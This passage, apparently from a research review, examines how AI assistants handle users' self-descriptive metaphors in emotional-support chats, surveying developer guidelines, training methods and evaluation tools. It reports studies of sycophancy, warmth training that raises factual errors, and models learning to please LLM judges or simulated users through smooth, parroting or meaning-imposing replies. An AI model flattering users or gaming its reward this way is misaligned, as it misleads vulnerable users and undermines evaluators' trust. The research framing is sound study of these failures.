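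The comparison has limits. A metaphor is an attempt to describe how the user feels, so a listener has to interpret it, at least provisionally, while "I'm an immigrant" is a plain fact that needs no interpretation. Wrongly blaming someone's identity also repeats a stereotype and mostly burdens groups that already face such assumptions, while a wrong guess about the house metaphor harms one person's account of themselves. Goel and colleagues measured whether the post supported an explanation, not whether the explanation was true, and some of the original writers may have had troubles of that kind.

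The rates can't be applied to metaphor either. They may be low because developers have worked for years to reduce stereotyping. There is no sign of a similar effort to stop models from explaining users' metaphors, and models will probably interpret more when a sentence seems to call for it.

When the models received guidelines written with a clinician, the share of replies that blamed a marginalised identity fell to 0.3% in the first collection and 0.8% in the second, but the models also engaged less with the identity overall. An instruction not to interpret metaphors could similarly lead to careful replies that never mention the user's metaphor.

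### Keeping the user's words

An assistant might avoid some of these problems by staying close to the user's language. Research on whether models do so has mostly measured style, such as sentence structure and the use of small words like pronouns, and the results are mixed.

Outside emotional support, models readily adapt to the style of a conversation. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared models' continuations of existing dialogues with what the people had actually said next. The models moved strongly towards the style of the conversation, often further than the people had. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions adapted less. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) found that when two language models talk to each other, their sentence structures also grow more alike.

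In conversations about mental health, language models seem to match people's language less closely than other people do. *Can AI Be Your Therapist?* (Hardesty, 2025) describes research at the University of Southern California, co-led by Mina Kian and Kaleen Shrestha, that found language models worse than humans at building rapport. The researchers measured rapport by entrainment, the tendency of two speakers' language to become more alike, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less of it than either trained therapists or untrained people online. In a separate comparison with 20 conversations in each group, human supportive listeners matched the other person's style more closely than GPT-4 did (p = 0.03).

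These two groups of results may be compatible. A model that continues a dialogue between people has human replies to imitate, as the models in the therapy audit did, whereas an assistant that responds in its own trained style does not. But the mental health studies used old models and small samples, and current assistants could behave differently.

"Alignment" can also refer to shared themes rather than wording, and two people can discuss the same theme in entirely different metaphors. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025), for example, grouped what people told a robot into themes such as personal development and emotional strain in relationships.

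None of this research measures how often a model keeps a user's metaphor, and a model could match a user's style while dropping the metaphor. The closest figure is for paraphrasing, which Gueorguieva and colleagues found in 95–100% of replies from all six models they tested. They counted any restatement of what the person said, so the figure doesn't separate exact repetition from rewording.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

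OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both revise them. This section refers to OpenAI's Model Spec as it stood in 2025 and the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026.

Under the Model Spec, the assistant should be empathetic when users share personal struggles. When they only want to feel heard, it should generally hold back unrequested advice. If users mention suicide or self-harm, the assistant should help them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, without pretending to know what they are going through. An October 2025 revision added guidance on delusions and mania: the assistant can acknowledge a user's feelings without endorsing baseless beliefs.

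Anthropic's constitution relies more on general judgement. It asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic or flattering them. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should always refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information. The constitution also asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

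Neither document, in these versions, seems to have a rule about users' metaphors or a general rule against telling users what their feelings mean. OpenAI's instruction not to pretend to know what someone is going through comes closest, but it concerns users who mention suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's warning about reading too liberally would suit a statement like "I'm a house with the lights off", but it is about requests, and this user hasn't made one.

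A published rule is also weak evidence of what a model does. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all suggested ways to handle emotions in most of their replies, despite OpenAI's rule on unrequested advice. Some of those users had asked for help, so the suggestions didn't always break the rule. But the test also included people who were venting, some of whom may only have wanted to feel heard, so 85% is a high rate of suggestions.

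## Training an assistant to follow the user's meaning

Developers can change how an assistant replies by giving it a written instruction, which takes the least work, or by using more demanding methods, up to training it through whole conversations with simulated users. No study seems to have used any of these methods to teach an assistant to handle users' metaphors, so the instruction, preference pairs and simulated users suggested below are untested proposals. Researchers have, however, tried each method on emotional support or counselling in general.

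### Written instructions

Even a one-sentence instruction can change how a model replies. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no instruction, once as the writer's close friend, and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend role also made the model agree more with the writer's view of events and offer fewer alternatives to it, while the therapist role did the opposite. The differences were small, at 0.08 to 0.22 standard deviations.

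Neither role is quite right for a user's metaphor. An assistant told to act as a therapist might reinterpret more, and one told to act as a friend might agree too readily that the user's sister is to blame. It seems better to describe the behaviour itself:

When users describe themselves in a metaphor, they decide what it means. If they might be in danger, the assistant should first ask plainly about suicide. Otherwise, it should repeat a few of their words or ask one open question, but not in every message. It should not explain the image, and it should add a detail only if the detail is small, easy to refuse, and follows from something the user has said. If users correct the assistant's version, it should drop that version and use theirs. If they ask for practical help or stop using the image, it should answer in plain words. If they may mean the image literally, it should ask. The assistant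 can accept what users mean by a metaphor without agreeing with everything else they say.

Other instructions can conflict with this one. Many developers dislike parroting, and the therapist prompt in the "Move by Move" audit instructed models not to echo the client's phrases. An assistant given both instructions would have to break one.

Instructions also do little to curb sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight system prompts, including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy, on two 2024 models. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 77% of the time. The test forced the models to choose between two answers, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversation, and newer models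 may do better.

### Choosing a kind of reply before writing it

A developer can also make the model choose a kind of reply before writing it. Baldo and colleagues turned their ten kinds of therapist turn into tools, which are functions a model can call. Before each reply, the model had to call at least one tool, such as inquiry or interpretation, and then write a reply of that kind. In a comparison condition, they listed and described the same ten kinds in the system prompt.

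They then measured how far each model's habits were from those of human clinicians by taking the difference between their rates for each kind of turn and averaging these differences.

| Model | Average deviation with no list (percentage points) | List in the prompt | List as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
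| All three | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

The tools roughly halved the deviation, while putting the same list in the prompt had little effect. The tools may have worked better because the model had to commit to a choice, though the experiment didn't test this. Most of the improvement came from GPT, and Claude changed much less.

With the tools, the models also matched the clinician more often on individual turns. Baldo and colleagues had each model write four replies at the same point in a real session and checked whether at least one was the kind of reply the clinician had given there. The success rate rose from 55% to 63% when most of the psychologists labelling the session had to agree on the kind of reply the clinician gave, and from 66% to 73% when one psychologist's label was enough.

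The researchers measured no outcomes, so their results don't show whether replying more like a clinician helps people more. They also don't claim that the tools made the replies better or safer. For metaphor, the tools may even have had an unwanted effect. Interpretations became more common when models continued real sessions, reaching 4.3% of turns, and did not become rarer in simulated sessions. Human therapists are also imperfect examples to copy, since several of the CBT therapists interviewed in Oslo were more interested in their own metaphors than in their patients'.

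For metaphor, a developer could replace the ten tools with one for each of the five kinds of reply (repeating, exploring, extending, reinterpreting and answering in plain words) and a sixth for asking about suicide. The assistant would then leave a record each time it chose to reinterpret. That record wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model can call the tool for exploring and then write a different kind of reply, such as "Who turned the lights off?"

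*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) describes a more direct method, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Separate adjustments added emotional acknowledgement, an interpretation, and a follow-up question to replies. A developer might use this method to reduce interpretation without making the assistant colder, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### Example dialogues

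In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further on example dialogues to make its replies more like those in the examples. In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this with chats from Sahar, an Israeli suicide-prevention service. They chose 800 chats in Hebrew and 800 in Arabic that the counsellors had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness. Compared with ordinary models, the fine-tuned models suggested replies closer to what the counsellors had written, both in meaning and in strategy, such as whether to reflect or to suggest something.

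The counsellors rated their own chats, so a high rating doesn't show that the person in distress felt helped. The system is also meant to suggest replies to a trained counsellor, who can ignore a bad one. Still, 800 chats per language is few enough that a small team could assemble a similar collection about metaphor.

Ordinary chats probably contain few cases of someone correcting another person's reading of their metaphor, so the team would have to write some. In these, the assistant would guess wrong, the user would correct it, and the assistant would accept the correction. Astrin and colleagues trained their model to predict only the counsellor's words, not the help-seeker's. The team should also exclude the assistant's wrong guess from the words the model is trained to predict, or the model will learn to make the guess as well as to recover from it.

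### Training for warmth

Developers may want an assistant for distressed users to sound warmer, and they can fine-tune it to do so. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the side effects on five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

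The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy changed little or improved, which suggests that warmth itself caused the extra errors.

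Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth causes the damage. In October 2026 they reported that fine-tuning on similar conversations with no change of tone did at least as much damage as fine-tuning on warm ones. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a test of common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% either way. They attribute the damage to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. When they trained on examples that resembled the tests, and used a warm tone only for emotional support, most of the damage disappeared. Llama also resisted sycophancy more often, but still in only 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%.

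Both teams may be partly right. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only small models and used about ten times as many conversations, which may have been enough to harm those models whatever the tone. The cold-style control used larger models, and their results did seem to depend on tone. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues also rewarded one model for empathy, and its empathy improved but its factual recall and honesty got worse. Conversely, *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal activity to reduce sycophancy also made it less warm.

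An assistant should defer to users about what their metaphors mean, but not about matters of fact such as how a drug works. If a user explains that the lights in their metaphor are off so that nobody will knock, the assistant should accept that, but it shouldn't accept a claim that antidepressants work within a day. Training examples need to include both kinds of statement, or an assistant that learns to accept corrections about a metaphor may also learn to accept false claims about medicine.

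### Preference pairs

In preference training, a developer shows the model two replies to the same message and marks one as better. *Direct preference optimisation* is a common way of doing this. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), which applies it to counselling, gives the formula. In simpler notation, the loss that training tries to reduce for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁/r₁) − log(p₂/r₂)])

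Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and rejected replies, and r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities the original model gave them. β sets how strongly changes from the original probabilities count, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. It falls by the same amount if the preferred reply stays as likely and the rejected one becomes a quarter as likely. A model can therefore lower its loss just by making the rejected replies less likely, so the choice of rejected reply is very important.

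*Rolling With Resistance* deliberately uses this property. When a client argues against changing a habit, a counsellor can fail by giving in or by confronting the client, and the researchers could use either failure as the rejected reply. They found that counsellor models trained this way can become more attuned to the client but do less to pursue the goal of the session. An assistant trained on metaphor could similarly become so attentive to the house metaphor that it never helps the user write to their sister.

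These three pairs are a proposal for the running example. The user has already said they aren't thinking about suicide.

| Situation | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| The user has written "I'm a house with the lights off." | "A house with the lights off. What kind of off is that?" | "Even in the darkest house, an ember still glows in the grate." |
| The user adds, "Off on purpose. So nobody knocks." | "So nobody knocks. Tell me more if you like, or leave it there." | "You've drawn every curtain against a world that won't stop hammering." |
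| The assistant has suggested a note on the door, and the user replies, "No, she'd correct the spelling." | "No note, then. You'd let her in if she'd just sit down." | "Then let the door speak for you, with one candle in the window." |

Each rejected reply is more vivid than the preferred one and decides some of the meaning for the user. The ember adds hope, the curtains and hammering turn visitors into attackers, and the candle substitutes a new detail for one the user has just refused. The replies in each pair are about the same length, so the model can't succeed by learning to write less. The second preferred reply contains no question, because otherwise the model might learn that a good reply always ends with one.

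A full set would need many other metaphors and some pairs in which the vivid reply is preferred, for example when a user asks for help turning the house metaphor into a poem. It would also need pairs in which the user wants the assistant to agree with something false.

It matters who chooses the preferred reply. In a separate part of their study, Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to rate replies written in the three roles. These raters found the roles about equally helpful, and as a group they noticed only 18 of the 30 instances in which two clinically trained raters agreed that a reply endorsed the user's view or intensified the emotion. Adding an ember is a different fault, but it also sounds kind. Raters who choose the reply they like may well choose a reply that adds one, so they need a written rule and examples. The trained raters also agreed only modestly with each other about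 endorsement, at 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The problem remains when a model chooses between replies. For *ChatThero* (2025), a chatbot for addiction recovery, GPT-4o ranked candidate replies to a simulated patient on empathy, clinical relevance, safety and concreteness. None of these criteria measures whether the reply lets the user decide what their metaphor means, so a vivid reinterpretation could score well on all four.

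### Training with simulated users

Preference pairs deal with one reply at a time. In reinforcement learning with simulated users, the model holds a whole conversation, receives a reward for how it went, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. This is the most demanding method because the developer must build both a believable simulated user and a sound way of scoring the conversation.

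Training with simulated patients can produce skills that carry over to conversations with people. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to interview simulated patients, then had psychiatrists play patients in 60 pairs of text conversations. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, rated the trained model above the original in 76.7% of pairs. In separate tests designed to provoke mistakes, the trained model underestimated urgent dangers in 12.9% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the original.

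The trained model also took a median of 60 turns per conversation, compared with 8 for the original. An interview that long may suit a psychiatric assessment, but not a user who is already exhausted.

The result also depends on how the simulated users behave. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed that simulated clients often stop resisting after a few turns and go along with whatever the counsellor says. They built a client simulator called CARS to prevent this. Each client has a set of beliefs drawn from cognitive therapy, such as an expectation of being judged. If the counsellor touches on a sensitive subject in a way that confirms such a belief, the client becomes defensive or avoids the topic, but the client may cooperate if the counsellor doesn't confirm it.

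They also built a counsellor, STREAMS-RL, with two parts. The first chooses one of 15 strategies, such as clarifying, reassuring or confronting, and the second writes the reply. Reinforcement learning trained the first part, using

R = R(emotion) + R(stage)

The emotion reward rises as the simulated client's mood improves, and a separate classifier checks the improvement. The stage reward is positive when the session advances through a planned sequence and negative when it strays from that sequence.

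Four licensed CBT practitioners rated STREAMS-RL 4.23 out of 5 for the effectiveness of its strategies, but 3.51 for making progress after the client resisted. Qin and colleagues suggest it carried out its strategies too rigidly. A version that used the same strategy chooser but had GPT-5.4 write the replies scored 4.31 for effectiveness and 4.05 for progress after resistance.

### When the judge prefers smooth replies

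Qin and colleagues argue that language models used as judges give higher scores to counsellors who keep a conversation smooth. Their judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, gave some of its highest scores to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, whose clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns. But when clients resisted, these models mostly gave information and asked safe questions, which the researchers consider avoidance.

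The argument is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They write that the practitioners' ratings contradict the judge's rankings, yet the practitioners didn't rate GPT-5.4 or any other general-purpose model working alone. Among the systems they did rate, the practitioners' favourite was also the one the judge scored highest for skill in cognitive therapy. High cooperation could also mean that GPT-5.4 handled its clients well. Because DeepSeek-v3.2 both played the clients and judged the sessions, the study can't separate the effects of how it scores sessions from the effects of how it plays clients.

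Even a slight preference for smoothness in the judge would do more damage in training than in testing. It puts some models in the wrong order in a test, but training adjusts the model to raise the judge's scores, and repeated updates can turn the preference into a strong habit.

Suppose an assistant tells a simulated user, "You're scared to let the light in." A compliant user answers, "Yes, I suppose I am", and the judge sees warmth, insight and agreement. If the assistant instead asks, "What kind of off is that?", the user may answer, "I don't know", which looks like less progress to the judge. The model would learn to reinterpret the user's metaphors rather than ask about them. It would also get no practice in accepting corrections, because this user never makes any.

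*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) provides evidence of a related effect. Some of its simulated users wanted validation, while others wanted to reflect on or analyse their situation. Over training, the model's endorsement of the second group rose from 0.71 to 0.92. The model seems to have treated everyone in the way that pleased the users who wanted validation, partly because a user's first message gave little indication of their goal.

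Replacing the emotion score with a rating of the whole dialogue as the reward helped only somewhat. By one judge's scores, the effect of including validation-seeking users was still about three quarters as large. The model also rarely tried challenging a user, so there were few such replies to reward. Training on metaphor could have the same difficulty if nearly all the replies a model tries contain an interpretation.

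To train an assistant on metaphor, a developer could create three simulated users who all begin with "I'm a house with the lights off." One would be exhausted, one hiding and one abandoned, and the assistant wouldn't be told which. If it always guessed exhaustion, it would be right only a third of the time, so it would have a reason to ask. Each user would object when a reply contradicted their hidden meaning, much as CARS clients resist when a reply confirms their fears. The developer should also include users who ignore the image, ask for practical help, mean it literally or enjoy playing with it.

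The reward shouldn't depend mainly on whether the user cheers up, because someone can feel understood and still be sad. It could also change during the conversation, favouring exploration early and practical help once the user asks for it. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewards that change from turn to turn and reports better scores on tests of emotional support. It also warns that such rewards can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive. A more persuasive assistant could lead users to abandon what they originally meant without noticing.

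### Likely failures

A developer who follows these proposals will probably see some of the following problems.

| Failure | How it shows | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parroting | The assistant answers "So nobody knocks", then "So she tidies", then "So you lay on the floor" | The reward counts how many of the user's words appear in the reply | Reject repetition when the user has asked for something else |
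| Endless questions | The user asks what to text their sister, and the assistant asks what kind of text it would be | The reward favours gathering information | Prefer a direct answer after any practical request |
| Avoiding all imagery | The assistant answers the line about the house with "It sounds like you're experiencing low mood" | Every rejected reply in training was vivid | Add pairs in which using the user's image is better |
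| Scripted disclaimers | Every reply begins "Only you can say what your metaphor means" | The judge rewards replies that state the rule | Reject replies that announce the rule without following it |

Parroting and endless questions are hard to spot in single replies, because a reply such as "So nobody knocks" is good the first time and becomes a problem only when the pattern repeats. The remedies can also work against each other. If a developer penalises repetition too heavily, the assistant may start paraphrasing the user's metaphor and change its meaning, for example by turning "a house with the lights off" into "sitting in the dark".

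## Testing whether the assistant followed the user's meaning

After a developer trains an assistant, someone has to check whether it follows what users mean or has only learned to sound as if it does. There seems to be no ready-made test for this. The proposed test below combines tools that researchers built for interviews, counselling and question answering. Nobody has tried these tools together. The test starts with single replies, moves on to whole conversations with simulated users, and ends with a trial involving real users.

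### Rating single replies

The best existing tool for testing single replies is the cleanness rating, which clean language researchers use to check how much an interviewer has influenced an interviewee's answers. Cairns-Lee and colleagues define six categories, based on the three ways a question can lead the interviewee: introduced content, presupposition and evaluation.

| Category | Definition |
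|---|---|
| Classically clean | A question from the standard clean language list, built from the speaker's words and near-universal ideas |
| Clean repeat | An accurate recap of the speaker's words, with no question |
| Contextually clean | A question that introduces the agreed topic, or stays within the logic of what the speaker has described, and adds as little as possible |
| Mildly leading | A question or statement that suggests an answer, where the speaker's response shows no sign of having followed it |
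| Strongly leading | A question or statement that strongly suggests an answer, where the speaker's response follows it |
| Other | Encouragement such as "mm-hmm", a remark about the conversation itself, or an answer to the speaker's question |

Here is how the rating applies to five replies to "I'm a house with the lights off."

| Reply | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What kind of off is that?" | Classically clean | Adds only the idea of a kind |
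| "A house with the lights off." | Clean repeat | Adds nothing and asks nothing |
| "Would you tell me more about that house with the lights off?" | Contextually clean | Isn't on the standard list, but adds no detail |
| "Maybe there's still one small lamp on in a back room." | Mildly or strongly leading | Adds a lamp, a room and some hope |
| "It sounds as if you've been shutting people out." | Mildly or strongly leading | Adds other people and a motive |

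The last two ratings can't be decided until the user answers. If the user responds to the lamp with "I turned them off myself", the lamp doesn't seem to have influenced them, and the reply was mildly leading. If they write "yeah, a small one, I suppose", they may have added the lamp only because the assistant mentioned it, and the reply was strongly leading. The reply is harder to rate if they write "No, it's dark everywhere", because they rejected the lamp but also described more darkness than before.

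*Clean Language Interviewing as a second-person method in the Science of Consciousness* (Nehyba and Lawley, 2020) describes a real case in which an interviewer asked a woman how she was "deciding" how productive a coaching session had been, though she had never said she was deciding anything. She answered with her own image, whether "the lights" went off, so Nehyba and Lawley rated the question only mildly leading.

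A tester who has only single replies can therefore separate clean replies from leading ones, but can't tell how strongly the leading ones led the user. The same reply can also get a worse rating when the user is compliant, so comparing assistants fairly requires testing them with the same users, or at least the same kinds of user.

A high cleanness rating isn't always good. If the user asks what to text their sister and the assistant replies "What kind of text is that?", the question is classically clean but useless. "I'm sorry it's this hard" counts as leading because the user never said "hard". Cairns-Lee and colleagues offer 90% clean as a guideline for research interviews and warn against applying the rating mechanically. An assistant that gives practical help should score below 90%, so a tester should apply the rating only to replies about the metaphor.

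### Measuring how much a reply adds

Rating thousands of replies by hand is slow, but software can do part of the work. *StoryMI*, the system for generating counselling dialogues, includes two measures of how far a counsellor's reflection departs from what the client said.

The first is similarity. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings shows how alike they are, from −1 to 1, and *StoryMI* rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

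similarity = (1 + cosine) / 2

The second measure is new content, the share of the reply's content words that have no close match in the client's message:

new content = new content words / all content words in the reply

Content words exclude common words such as "the" and "you". A word counts as new if its cosine similarity with every content word in the client's message is below 0.8. The two measures together determine a label.

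| Label | Similarity | New content |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Above 0.9 | Below 15% |
| Rephrase | Above 0.75 | Below 35% |
| Paraphrase | Above 0.5 | Below 60% |
| Summary | Any other combination | Any other combination |

*StoryMI* illustrates the measures with a client who says "I feel so tired" and a counsellor who replies "It sounds like you are exhausted." The reply has two content words, "sounds" and "exhausted." "Exhausted" is close enough to "tired" not to count as new. "Sounds" counts as new, although it is only part of a polite way to start the sentence, so new content is 50%. With an assumed similarity of 0.70, the reply counts as a paraphrase.

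The system's designers wanted reflections to add something, so they treated paraphrases and summaries as the better kind and expected them to make up more than half of a counsellor's reflections. A test of whether an assistant leaves a metaphor's meaning to the user would have to reverse this preference, at least for the first few replies.

### Two ways the measures fail

If the assistant asks, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", the content words are "thinking" and "killing". Neither resembles anything in the line about the house, so the question counts as 100% new content and is labelled "summary". *StoryMI* applies these labels only to reflections, but a tester who penalised new content in every reply would penalise the assistant for a question it may need to ask. The cleanness rating has the same problem, because the question raises a subject the user hasn't mentioned.

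The tester should leave safety questions out of the score and judge them separately. VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation of how chatbots handle suicide risk, is one tool for this. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares it with clinicians' judgements. Raters mark each aspect of a conversation as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. An assistant that misses a user's suicide risk should fail, even if its other replies are good.

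The opposite failure is more dangerous because the scores look good. If the user describes a house with the lights off and the assistant replies "A house with the lights on", it has reversed the user's meaning. But the usual lists of common words that such software ignores include both "on" and "off", so the software would detect no new content in the reply.

Similarity scores are unlikely to catch the mistake. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The software flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. In one, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became an instruction to administer the drug, yet the two sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.96, which is 0.98 on *StoryMI*'s scale. At most one of the new sentence's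 seven content words (14%) is new. If *StoryMI*'s embedding model gave a similar figure, its thresholds would label the reversed instruction a repeat.

This happens because reversing a statement usually takes only one or two words, whereas restating it faithfully in fresh language replaces most of the words. In Frias's examples, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and faithful restatements shared about 6%. A reversal can be even harder to detect in a longer text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a long sentence about research grants for which adding "very well" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, and negating the sentence gave 0.98.

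Frias also tried taking word overlap into account, which is close to what *StoryMI* does by combining its two measures. Frias tuned this combination on one collection of examples and tested it on two others. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on one but only 53% on the other, which came from a separate writing session, and guessing would give 50%. Frias's collections were small, and the strongest embedding models could often tell a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same number of words with the original. For now, though, a tester should use these measures only to choose which replies people read first. People should also read a random sample of the replies labelled "repeat", because any reversals the measures missed would be among them.

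### One metaphor with three hidden meanings

Neither tool can show whether the assistant understood the user, because that depends on what the user meant. With simulated users, the tester knows the intended meaning because they decided it in advance.

The tester writes 30 characters who differ in age, circumstances and writing style. As in the training proposal, each character has three versions, one exhausted, one hiding and one abandoned. All 90 users begin with the same line about the house. After a few exchanges, each user asks, "So what should I do tonight?" To answer, the assistant has to act on some understanding of the metaphor. Suggesting a quiet evening alone would suit the exhausted user but hurt the abandoned one.

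Raters who know the hidden meaning then decide whether the assistant's last reply fits it, relies on a different one, or leaves the meaning open. These figures for three assistants are invented.

| Assistant | Fits the user's meaning | Imposes another meaning | Leaves it open | Characters it got right in all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes exhaustion | 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
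| Asks before advising | 66 | 9 | 15 | 16 of 30 |
| Only repeats the user's words | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 of 30 |

The first assistant is right in 30 conversations and imposes a meaning in the other 60. The last column shows that its 30 successes are luck, because it never gets all three versions of a character right. An assistant that guessed at random would get all three right for about one character in 27. A tester who counted only imposed meanings would rank the third assistant first, because it imposes none, even though it helps no one.

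The simulated users need rules about what to reveal. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user answers only from the intended meaning of its ambiguous question, and says "That is irrelevant" when that meaning doesn't supply an answer. A distressed person is more likely to say "I don't know". In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden fact only when a question closely matches it, and never volunteers anything more.

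The simulated user in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) had instructions to deflect open-ended questions, which makes sense if the assistant is supposed to ask for a specific missing detail. When the user is speaking in metaphor, those instructions would penalize the assistant for asking "Is there anything else about that?" and reward it for asking "Are you hiding from someone?" The simulated user should instead answer an open question about the metaphor with one detail in its own words, such as "Off on purpose."

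The users should also differ in how cooperative they are. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) varies how directly and reliably its simulated users answer while keeping their goals the same. In this test, a third of the users could answer freely, a third could answer very briefly, and a third could go along with the assistant's wrong guesses. The last group matters most, because the raters will know when a user has agreed to a wrong meaning.

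A language model playing a user doesn't always follow its instructions, and when it reveals too much, it makes the assistant look more perceptive than it is. The tester therefore has to check the simulated user's answers too. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports a check of 667 answers given to each of two assistants. The simulated user was supposed to reveal one detail at a time, but it gave two or more in 31% of its answers to one assistant and 20% of its answers to the other. It rarely volunteered details that the assistant hadn't asked about.

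A developer who trains an assistant with simulated users of this kind needs to test it with different metaphors and characters. Otherwise the assistant may pass because it has learned how to respond to a metaphor used in training, such as a dark house.

### Scoring how an assistant takes a correction

An assistant can ask a good question and then fail to use the answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this failure as the main remaining weakness in conversations where a model answers factual questions. With a distressed user, the same failure would be recommending an early night after the user says "I turned them off on purpose."

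An assistant that never guesses will never need correcting, so the tester has to create the occasion. The simplest way is to put the same wrong guess into every transcript as if the assistant had written it, for example "It sounds as if you're worn out." The simulated user replies, "No, I'm not tired. I turned them off." The assistant then continues for three more turns, and raters give it a score:

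- **0** if it defends the guess or repeats it.
- **1** if it accepts the correction but later returns to the guess, perhaps in a milder form.
- **2** if it drops the guess and uses the user's version for the rest of the conversation.

Later turns can change the result substantially. If a hypothetical assistant accepts 24 of 30 corrections at first but goes back to talking about tiredness in nine of those conversations, only 15 corrections, or 50%, have lasted. If the test stopped after one reply, the success rate would be 80%.

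As in training, a few of the corrections should be false statements of fact, which the assistant shouldn't accept. The tester should report the results for these separately.

### How well raters agree

All of these scores depend on people agreeing about what a reply does, and they agree least where this test needs it most. Baldo and colleagues measured agreement among five licensed psychologists with Krippendorff's alpha:

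alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The psychologists' agreement, measured by alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.65 for reflecting what a client had said without adding an explanation, but only 0.45 for interpreting it. An alpha of 0.45 means they disagreed 55% as much as they would have by chance. This test has to distinguish reflecting from interpreting. A model that Baldo and colleagues used as a classifier agreed with the psychologists slightly better than they agreed with one another, at 0.67 for reflecting and 0.54 for interpreting, but its labels can't be much more certain than the human labels used to check them.

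Raters have agreed more closely on the cleanness rating. In ten interviews with 630 questions, Nehyba and Lawley found an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.72, with a range of 0.48 to 0.94 between interviews. The ICC is another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect. But the raters were experts in the method and used an earlier, four-category version of the rating. They were also rating trained interviewers, whose questions were mostly clean and probably easy to classify.

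Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, report a seemingly more encouraging ICC of 0.76 for interpretation among trained students, but they define interpretation as communicating an understanding of the client's feelings, which would include many replies that Baldo and colleagues call reflecting. The 0.76 is also the reliability of three students' ratings averaged together. By the standard formula, one student's rating would have a reliability of about 0.52.

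Clinical experts can disagree about how good a reply is. Three psychiatrists rated 360 model replies on eight qualities for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. They differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, because each had a coherent but different view of good care, which averaging their scores would have hidden.

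| Source | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nehyba and Lawley | 12 experts, two or three per interview | How clean a question was | ICC 0.72 |
| Baldo and colleagues | Five psychologists | Reflecting | Alpha 0.65 |
| Baldo and colleagues | Five psychologists | Interpreting | Alpha 0.45 |
| Chen and colleagues | Three students per item | Interpretation, defined more broadly | ICC 0.76 |
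| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Three psychiatrists | Eight qualities of a reply | ICC 0.09–0.30 |

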